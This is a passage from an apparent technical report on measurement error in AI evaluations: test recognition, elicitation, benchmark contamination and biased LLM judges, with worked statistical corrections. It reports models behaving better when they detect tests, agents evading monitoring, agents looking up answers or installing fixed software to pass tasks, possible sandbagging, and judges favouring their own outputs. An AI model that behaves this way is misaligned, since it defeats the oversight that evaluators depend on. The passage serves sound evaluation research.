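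*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that avoided this ambiguity because the researchers knew the right answer. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, and steering then made it behave during tests as it did with real users. So steering can work when the difference is planted, but a difference that arose by itself during training may be represented differently inside the model.

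### Working out the bias

Suppose an agent recognises 40% of the scenarios in an evaluation as tests. It behaves badly in 0.5% of those and in 3% of the rest. The evaluation reports

0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 3% = 2.0%.

If the agent would have behaved badly in 3% of the recognised scenarios too, had it taken them for real, then use would show about 3%. In general,

recognition bias = r × (b_test − b_real),

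where r is the share of scenarios recognised, b_test is the rate of bad behaviour in them, and b_real is the rate they would produce if the agent took them for real. Here the bias is 0.4 × (0.5 − 3) = −1.0 percentage point.

Nobody observes b_real, so the example uses the 3% from the scenarios that the agent did not recognise. This is valid only if the recognised and unrecognised scenarios are otherwise alike, and they may well not be. In the audit of Mythos Preview, the clear cases in which the model said it recognised a test came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which it was told that a misaligned AI had stolen it, and from scenarios designed to look like tests.

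The assumption can fail badly. Suppose that half of the scenarios are extreme, and that the agent recognises 70% of these and never misbehaves in them. The other half are ordinary. The agent recognises 10% of those and misbehaves in 4%, whether it recognises them or not. The evaluator would see the same figures as before, 0.5% bad behaviour with recognition and 3% without, although recognition has no effect and the bias is zero. The assumption can also make the estimated rate too low. If the recognised scenarios are the most tempting ones, and the agent would have misbehaved in 8% of them in real life, the true rate is 5%.

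An evaluator can test the assumption by running each scenario many times and comparing runs of the same scenario in which the model does and does not recognize the test. In the constructed case, the rate for ordinary scenarios would be 4% in both groups, and the apparent effect would disappear. But the comparison can still mislead if it relies on the model saying that it is being tested. A model that was already going to refuse may mention a test while explaining the refusal, so the refusal would cause the remark.

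Random assignment removes that problem. The evaluator runs the scenarios with and without steering, or with and without the details that reveal the test, and compares the overall rates. This needs many runs when the behaviour is rare. Detecting a difference between 2% and 3% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 3,800 independent runs in each group. Finding "no significant effect" in a few hundred runs is therefore weak evidence against a bias of this size.

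The first estimate is too small if the agent sometimes recognises a test without saying so. Suppose it says it recognises the test in 40% of scenarios and silently recognises it in another 20%, again misbehaving in 0.5% of them. The 3% rate measured where it said nothing then combines scenarios it silently recognised with those it did not recognise, and the rate in the latter is 4.25%. If all the scenarios are otherwise alike, the rate in use would also be 4.25% and the bias would be −2.25 points.

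### Whether recognition is the main threat

One reason to regard test recognition as the main threat to alignment evaluations is that newer models detect tests better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. There is no easy remedy, since training a model to stop mentioning tests may make recognition less visible without making it rarer.

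*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that probes and models' statements that they recognise a test are only proxies, and that validating them requires data from deployment. Those data arrive too late for the most dangerous behaviour.

However, the average effects measured so far are mostly small. Anthropic found only modest behavioural effects in Claude Opus 4.8 and said the same of Claude Sonnet 5, even though that model's internals largely distinguished tests from real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statement that it is in a test has little effect on its behaviour. OpenAI's six models erred in the opposite direction, apparently because they misread the purpose of the test. Evaluators can partly fix this by writing clearer scenarios.

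How much a model's recognition of tests matters depends on what the evaluation is meant to establish. For an ordinary violation rate, a developer can compare the test with real traffic, and recognition looks like one error among several. Even misconduct in a few percent of sessions leaves enough records to study. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), for example, found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions. No such records exist for a claim that a model would never attempt serious sabotage, and small average effects of recognition are weak reassurance. A model that misbehaved only when it was confident that the situation was real and the stakes were high would pass nearly every test, so recognition may well be the largest error in the budget for this claim.

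### Weak elicitation

A capability evaluation can also record behaviour that differs from what the model does elsewhere, most often because the evaluator set it up badly. An unclear prompt, a missing tool or a low setting for reasoning effort will make a capable model fail. Capability elicitation is the work of finding a set-up that brings out the ability the evaluator wants to measure. (A model may also underperform on purpose, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that its monitoring found no instances.)

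Like a tight token budget, weak elicitation biases the score downwards if the claim is about the most a model can do. For a claim about typical use, a heavily tuned set-up can bias it upwards, because ordinary users will not do the same tuning. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore ties elicitation to the purpose of the evaluation, and sets out roughly these steps:

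1. Divide the items into three separate sets: two to five for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation.
2. Try the exploratory items by hand, read the transcripts, and compare the results with published scores. A large discrepancy may mean that the provider is serving a degraded version of the model.
3. Adjust the instructions, format and reasoning effort on the tuning set, by hand or with a language model that rewrites prompts. Record each change, the reason for it and its effect.
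4. Document the sampling settings, the provider and whether safeguards were on, together with any attempt to get round them.
5. Fix the set-up, then run it on the evaluation set, which nobody should have looked at during tuning.

According to the guidance, tuning on the same items that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts that all have a true success rate of 60%, and their measured scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring prompt will score about 65.6% on average, but its expected score on fresh items is still 60%.

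Li and colleagues followed the same principle when they measured recognition. They used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model, then checked those questions on other transcripts. They did this because one fixed set of questions had understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

With a small pool, the suggested proportions can leave too few items for a precise final estimate. An evaluator who keeps 25% of a 500-item pool for the final run has 125 items, which doubles the standard error compared with using all 500. Tuning on 100 items and keeping 400 raises it by only 12%. According to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more.

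## Contamination: models that have seen the test

Even if no evaluator looks at the final items during tuning, the model's training data may have included them. This contamination is a bias because it usually raises capability scores and lowers measured violation rates.

### How a test reaches the model

The most direct route is through training data. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from bugs that open-source projects have already fixed, and many developers train models on those projects' code. Screening does not always help. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3, which its developers had screened for test items. One dataset contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word. (The developers have since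 fixed the error.)

Models also train on close equivalents of test items. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competition programming. The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One match, for example, is a function that flattens a nested list, which anyone learning to program would learn to write.

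A model with web access can also find answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the pages that the search agent Tongyi DeepResearch opened while answering medical questions. It opened a page that gave the answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian entrance exams. Coding tools give models other ways to get answers. In its own test logs, NIST found agents that installed a newer version of the software they were supposed to repair.

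### How much a leak adds

The inflation depends on how many items leaked and how much the leak helps on them:

inflation = leaked share × (accuracy on leaked items − accuracy on the same items without the leak).

Suppose 20% of the items leaked, and a model gets 95% of those right but 60% of the clean ones. If the leaked items are otherwise as hard as the clean ones, the leak adds 0.2 × (95 − 60) = 7 percentage points, and the model scores 67% instead of 60%. A test with ten times as many items from the same pool would have about the same share of leaked items, so the score would still be about 67%, with less random error.

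On MedMCQA, the agent answered 94.9% of the leaked questions correctly and 84.7% of the others. With 24.3% of the questions leaked, this inflates the score by 0.243 × 10.2 = 2.5 points. The inflation can be smaller even when a larger share of questions has leaked. For 60 of 100 questions from a US medical licensing exam, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and its answer, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

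Wang and colleagues report the largest score inflation as 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. That figure seems to compare the overall score of 24.8% with the 20.8% score on questions where the agent's searches returned no suspicious web addresses. But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers cannot have added more than about 2 points.

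Blocking the leak and rerunning the same items gives a better estimate. Anthropic did this when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. An improved detector flagged 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, the agents still solved eight of them, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, which probably overcorrects, since the team solved most of its flagged questions on the rerun.

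Imitations can have a much larger effect because they also help with items that nobody copied. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on imitations of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. When the imitations made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimate for real training data, accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. Their search of Olmo 3's data found no natural imitations of MuSR, so the result shows what such training would do, not that published MuSR scores are inflated. The models may also have learned to reason better in general. Their scores on a related test stayed flat, but those scores were already near chance.

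### What the checks can show

Developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for text that matches the test, such as 13 identical words in a row. This finds verbatim copies but misses reworded ones, and it requires access to the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' screening methods to the imitations they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

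Outsiders can instead ask a model to recite the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a large such test from February. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, correct fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. When the evidence of contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

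All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

Nobody guesses line numbers, so this is strong evidence of exposure. It is weak evidence about the size of the inflation, because OpenAI does not report how many tasks were affected, and a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to write it. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning placed it in the right version of the software. If memory explained all 31 successes, it would account for 6.2 points of the score on these 500 tasks. (The next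 sections return to tests that reject correct answers.)

A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so a failure to recite a test is only weak evidence that the model has not seen it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement partly because no model could recite a complete fix from it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation because of faulty tasks, not contamination.

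An evaluator can also remove the items that a model seems to have memorised and see whether the result holds. According to *Section 6*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's gains on SWE-bench held at every level of filter strictness.

Evaluators estimate the inflation directly by writing a parallel test with new items of the same kind. The best-known early example is GSM1k, a 2024 set of school mathematics problems that imitates the public benchmark GSM8K. Several models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

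The comparison works only if the new items are as hard as the old ones. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' scores on original questions and on paraphrases. On one benchmark, even clean models, which had not seen the test, scored 21 points lower on the paraphrases because the rewording had made the questions harder. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean model's drop in score from every other model's drop.

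They tested this correction on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on known material. After the correction, models trained on the test items scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases. Models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions showed almost no difference. The method missed models trained on the paraphrases, but comparing the paraphrases with entirely new questions detected those models by a gap of 33 points.

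Scores can drop on new items for reasons other than a leak. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) presents 335 questions that depend on facts from the preceding 90 days. Search agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on these than on BrowseComp, though people needed about as much effort for both. Without search tools, the agents answered up to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions within four attempts, but fewer than 2% of the new ones. General knowledge can produce this pattern even if no questions leaked. The whole drop matters for measuring search ability, but only an unknown part of it is due to contamination.

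A model cannot have trained on questions written after its training data ended, so dates may offer a simpler check. Xiao and Cheng tried to compare models from before and after each benchmark's release, but for 9 of 11 benchmarks, none of the 12 models was old enough to rule out exposure. In a larger set, the few models that were old enough were also much weaker, so the comparison could not separate the effect of exposure from that of ability. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing one model's results on older and newer questions, again provided that the questions are equally hard.

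### When contamination changes a ranking

Contamination narrows the gap between two models that have had equal exposure to the test items. If both models had seen the same fifth of the items and got 95% of those right, models with clean accuracies of 60% and 70% would score 67% and 75%. If only the weaker model had seen those items, it would score 67% against the stronger model's 70%, and it would score higher than the stronger model if it had seen 30% of the items.

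Models differ in their exposure to test answers. When NIST checked 11 models on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it found three cases of GPT-5 looking up a solution online, one of o3 doing so, and none among the other nine. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) reports that models differ substantially in how sensitive their scores are to cues linked to contamination.

Xiao and Cheng nevertheless found little effect on rankings. They ranked 47 public models on the original questions and again on the paraphrases, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. No model moved more than three places. The method can detect larger shifts, since one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K.

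This is reassuring for comparisons across a wide range of ability, but less so for the top of a leaderboard. The 47 models are from the era of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the method cannot detect inflation that all of them share. Leading models also often have similar scores. In the comparison that Anthropic published with Opus 4.6, the top three scores on SWE-bench Verified were 80.9%, 80.8% and 80.0%. Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a model that had memorized five more fixes than its rivals could move from third place to first.

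### Public sets of harmful requests

Developers have good reason to train on published harmful requests, because they are ready-made examples of what an assistant should refuse. But an assistant that has learned to refuse those requests may still comply with new ones, so a test that reuses the published ones can make the assistant look safer than it is.

Suppose that 100 of the 500 requests in the running example come from a public set, and that the assistant has learned to refuse all of them. All 95 flagged responses then come from the other 400 requests, a rate of 95/1,600 = 5.9%. If the public requests would otherwise have drawn violations at the same rate, contamination has lowered the measured rate by 1.2 points, to 4.75%.

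Public test sets vary widely in how much they overlap with safety training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared three of them with one such corpus. In BeaverTails, 196 of 1,000 prompts overlapped with the corpus, 185 of them exactly, but in AdvBench only 2 of 520 did.

Evidence on the effect of contamination is harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety filters, which classify requests as harmful or harmless, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

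Part of this gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, which most filters easily classify correctly, while filters were supposed to block nearly all the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, dropped from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts overall, so it was hardly worse on the new ones. Qwen3Guard's drop is too large for the mix alone to explain, but the new prompts also disguise their intent as business or research, and some are so mild that a filter could reasonably let them through. Young acknowledges that the results do not prove contamination.

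*Intent Laundering* (2026) rewrote requests from the public test sets AdvBench and HarmBench to remove openly sinister wording while keeping the intent and the details. Across ten models, earlier conclusions about safety no longer held. The rewriting removed both the sinister wording and the familiar text, so the results cannot show which had prompted the refusals.

An evaluator could separate the two effects by adding a third set of requests, new but worded as bluntly as the public ones. The difference in results between the public requests and the new blunt ones would estimate contamination, and the difference between the new blunt ones and the disguised ones would estimate the effect of wording.

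### The price of private tests

Private test items avoid much of this problem. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT use. Outsiders cannot publish or train on these prompts, but they also cannot check whether the prompts are typical or the grades correct. OpenAI's reviewers could find faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could inspect its tasks. A company's private test may contain just as many faults, and outsiders would be unable to find them.

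Test items also become less secret with use, since an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the developer every item. Secrecy offers little protection against imitations of the test, which in the MuSR experiment raised scores on items the model had never seen. Writing the items is also expensive. OpenAI describes using experts to write and grade GDPval's tasks as resource-intensive.

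A third party can hold the items instead. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps private puzzles for its reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI and reports the scores itself. Anthropic could therefore train Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles from the first version without exposing the private ones. For tests whose items are public, NIST suggests that developers consider sharing solutions only on request, which would keep the solutions out of training data and search results but still let auditors check them.

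Evaluators can also publish some items, keep others of the same kind private, and treat the difference in scores as an estimate of contamination. A later section covers METR's comparison of this kind. The private set has to be large. To detect the 7-point inflation in the earlier example with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 740 items in each set.

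## Error from language models used as graders

Private items keep a model from learning the answers, but its responses still need grading. The single judge in the running example is like a survey coder who classifies every free-text answer alone. If that coder classifies every unclear job description as "clerical", the published share of clerical workers will be too high, however large the sample.

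A judge may change its verdict when it grades the same response again, it may err consistently in one direction, or its errors may depend on which model wrote the response. Each problem needs a different remedy. Evaluators can describe the resulting errors with two numbers, sensitivity (the share of true violations that the judge flags) and specificity (the share of harmless responses that it passes).

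### Verdicts that change on a repeat

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each, and asked which answer was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the one the same model gave most often for that pair. The figure was about 5% or less for half of the pairs, but above 20% for 28% of them. These results are close to a worst case, because Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality. The order of the two answers also varied between repeats, which probably accounts for some of the changes in verdict.

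Judges are more consistent when they only have to call a reply safe or unsafe. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had each judge grade the same 600 replies three times. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed across the three gradings for 0.5% of the replies, Claude Haiku 4.5's for 1.0%, and a DeepSeek chat model's for 4.8%.

Even a 1% error rate matters when violations are rare. Suppose that 2% of responses are violations and the judge reverses 1% of its verdicts at random. It wrongly flags 0.98% of all responses and wrongly passes 0.02%, so the measured rate is almost 3%. Grading more responses does not correct this, because wrong flags would still far outnumber missed violations. Grading each response three times and taking the majority verdict reduces the share of wrong verdicts from 1% to 0.03%, if the reversals are independent.

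### A constant leaning

Repeated grading cannot correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) assembled short science answers from known parts, so the right grade was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each answer against a ten-point checklist. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were absent and withheld credit for 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few points might remove much of the bias toward giving credit.

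No statistic computed from the judge's verdicts alone would have revealed this bias. A standard measure of a test's internal consistency was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones. An evaluator can measure a judge's bias only with responses whose correct grade is known.

Safety judges may err in the opposite direction, by flagging harmless responses. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, had people label 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had raised 43 false alarms and missed 3 violations, which gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 86%. It tended to flag a response for its topic even when the content was harmless. With that specificity, a judge would flag about 14% of an assistant's responses even if the assistant never broke the rules, about three times the 4.75% in the running example. Plain refusals are probably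 easier to grade than that study's mix of responses, but the comparison shows that a judge needs very high specificity when violations are rare.

Style can also mislead a judge. Zhou and colleagues added a fixed piece of text before or after each reply without changing the reply itself, so any new error came from the judge. One addition led GPT-4o-mini to pass 19.9% of the harmful replies it had previously flagged, but Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 0.4%. Another addition got 12.3% of harmful replies past Llama Guard 4, a model built for safety filtering, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was almost unaffected. Taking the majority of three gradings lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, so most of the error was systematic. Telling the same model in the grading prompt to ignore tone and framing lowered the rate to 1.7%.

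A check against human grades can miss a judge's bias toward apologetic answers. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judges two copies of the same answer, with an apology added to the start of one. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer. When the two answers came from different models, adding apologies to one model's answers shifted its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. The judges that agreed best with people were not necessarily the hardest to mislead. If most safe answers in the human-labelled data contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree with people most of the time.

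Accuracy also varies with the subject and form of the response. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that six judges were fairly reliable on violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most responses in that category unsafe, while the other judges mostly did not. Its stated reason was that a language model should not give such advice at all. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) reports that seven safety judges all missed most harmful responses in one disguised format, and that each also had failures of its own. A judge's overall sensitivity and specificity are therefore averages over many kinds of response, and they change with the mix of responses being graded.

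### Errors that depend on the model being graded

A judge's bias cancels out of a comparison between two models only if it affects both equally. Equal accuracy on both models does not guarantee this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example of two systems that both violate the rules half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet on average it reports violation rates of 46% and 60%. It must therefore catch 76% of the first system's violations and wrongly flag 16% of its harmless responses, against 90% and 30% for the second. In practice, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

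The best-studied case is self-preference, in which a judge grades its own responses, or those of its model family, too generously. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) held the answers fixed and changed the judge. For example, they tested whether a Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers more often than other judges did. Across four families of open models, judges gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. A simpler measure, which compares how one judge treats its own family and the others, tracked the quality of the answers almost perfectly, so it made Qwen, the strongest family, look heavily biased and Yi, the weakest, look unbiased.

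Language models used as graders can favor their own outputs even when the grading criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass specific tests, and then ran the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, also found that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family.

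In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias. Awuni and colleagues suggest this is probably because judges find text from their own model family easier to predict. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the effect by 61%.

The direction of self-preference bias varies between models, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down and 3 showed little bias either way. Using a grader from an unrelated developer avoids the most obvious conflict of interest.

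A panel of judges from several developers reduces self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues found that it does not eliminate it. A panel may also provide fewer independent opinions than it has members. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of 82 scientific papers. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. These figures measure shared criticisms, not shared mistakes, but models that notice the same things probably also miss the same things.

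### From the flagged rate to the true rate

If the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the true rate follows from the flagged rate. Let θ be the true violation rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the violations and a share 1 − Sp of the harmless responses, so

flagged rate = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

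Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, first released in November 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

In the running example, suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected rate is (0.0475 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 2.0%. Of the 95 flags, about 36 are real violations and 59 are false alarms. The judge also misses about 4 violations, too few to offset the false alarms. With these error rates, the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below 23% and too low when it is above that.

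The answer depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected violation rate | Real violations among the 95 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.1% | 56 |
| 0.97 | 2.0% | 36 |
| 0.96 | 0.9% | 16 |
| 0.95 | Below zero, so impossible | – |

Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 0.97, changing the sensitivity from 0.80 to 1.00 moves the corrected rate only from 2.3% to 1.8%.

The evaluator has to estimate both numbers from responses that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. If m₀ is the number of harmless responses with labels, m₁ the number of violations with labels and V the variance of the flagged rate, then

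variance of θ = [V + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

With 200 harmless responses, the specificity term contributes a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The sampling error calculated earlier, 0.67 points for the flagged rate, becomes 0.77 after division by 0.87. Together they give a standard error of 1.6 points, so the 95% interval around the corrected 2.0% runs from zero to about 5%. Adding more requests would not reduce the 1.4 points. To reduce it to 0.3, people would have to label about 4,100 harmless responses, more than the whole evaluation contains.

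Correcting for the judge's errors makes the estimate less biased but also less precise. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, while corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also ask whether an evaluator with a fixed number of human labels needs the judge. In the example, if people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses, their labels alone would give an estimate of the violation rate with a standard error of 1.0 point, which is more precise than the corrected estimate from 2,000 judged responses. Even with unlimited judged responses, the corrected estimate would be more precise than the one from human labels alone only if the judge's specificity exceeded about 0.986.

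### Correcting the average with a labelled subset

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels differently. It does not estimate sensitivity and specificity, only how far the judge's average is off. People label a random subset of the responses, and the evaluator calculates

estimate = judge's rate on the rest − (judge's rate on the subset − human rate on the subset).

Suppose people label 200 responses and find 5 violations, while the judge flags 10 of the same 200. The judge's rate on this subset is 2.5 percentage points too high. If the judge flags 4.75% of the remaining responses, the evaluator subtracts 2.5 points and reports 2.25%.

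This trusts the judge too much if its verdicts are noisy. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and adds only a fraction λ of the judge's information:

estimate = human rate on the subset + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the subset).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 drops the judge's grades. In the example, the best value is about 0.34.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that when the judge is imperfect and people label a random subset of responses, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. For yes-or-no grades, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest possible variance. Their formulas give the following standard errors for the running example if people label 200 of the 2,000 responses. For simplicity, the calculation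 treats all responses as independent.

| How the evaluator uses 200 human labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.5 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1.3 |
| Human labels alone | 1.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.8 |

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes between pairs of chatbots, using about 10% of the votes for calibration. Intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. However, the judges were poor and contributed almost nothing. Using only the 41 to 49 human votes in each subset would have given intervals about as narrow as those from PPI++.

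Deliberately choosing which responses people label can work better than choosing them at random. In the example, people could check all 95 flagged responses and a random 105 of the others, and weight the two groups by their size. The standard error would fall to about 0.5 points. This design is good at removing false alarms, but it only loosely limits how many violations the judge could have missed. The 105 would probably contain no missed violations, and finding none would rule out only a miss rate above 2.8% among the unflagged responses.

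As Lee and colleagues stress, the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if violations are more common in the labelled set than in the evaluation, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate in that case. Suppose the human labels come from an older version of the assistant that violated the rules 10% of the time. The judge would flag 11.7% of its responses, which is 1.7 points too high. Subtracting 1.7 points from the 4.75% flagged in the current evaluation gives 3.05%, when the true rate is 2.0%. An evaluator who can label a random sample of the current responses should use PPI++. One who has only old labels needs the Rogan-Gladen correction, and has to assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new responses.

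### One calibration for two models

That hope is the subject of Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler's main diagnostic is

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen correction. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmless and harmful responses equally often. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies every error. The second diagnostic is the difference in J between the two models under comparison.

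The diagnostics matter because evaluators would like to calibrate a judge once and reuse the result. If they apply the same sensitivity and specificity to both models, the specificity terms cancel, and

corrected difference = raw difference / J.

The correction can then enlarge the difference between two models' scores but can't change its sign. If the judge scores the wrong model higher, the correction makes that model's lead look larger.

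This happened on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. In its raw verdicts, Gemma trailed by 12.7 points, and the shared calibration widened this deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the calibration widened Gemma 3 12B's deficit from 11.5 points to 21.8.

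No method gave a good answer with a judge this poor. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen formula gave an interval for Mistral Large of −64 to +53 points. PPI++ gave the right sign but overstated the lead, at 14.9 points.

The judges did better on the mathematics questions, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both of those intervals excluded zero. When two models have similar scores, an interval for the difference in J that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing a calibration.

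J is also limited for safety work because it does not depend on how common violations are. Most of the flags from the judge in the running example are false, even though it has a high J of 0.87. An evaluator should therefore also compare the judge's false-alarm rate with the flagged rate, here 3% with 4.75%. When the two are close, the corrected rate depends on the small difference between them. Small changes in specificity can also distort comparisons. If two versions of the assistant both violate the rules 2% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.97 on one and 0.96 on the other, their flagged rates will differ by about one percentage point.

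### When people disagree about the right grade

All of these corrections treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that some fixed procedure has settled their disagreements. But people often disagree, and when violations are rare, a few doubtful labels matter. If people label 200 responses as harmless and the judge flags 6 of them, the judge's estimated specificity is 0.97. If it flags 8, the estimate is 0.96. Two disputed labels can move the corrected violation rate from 2.0% to 0.9%.

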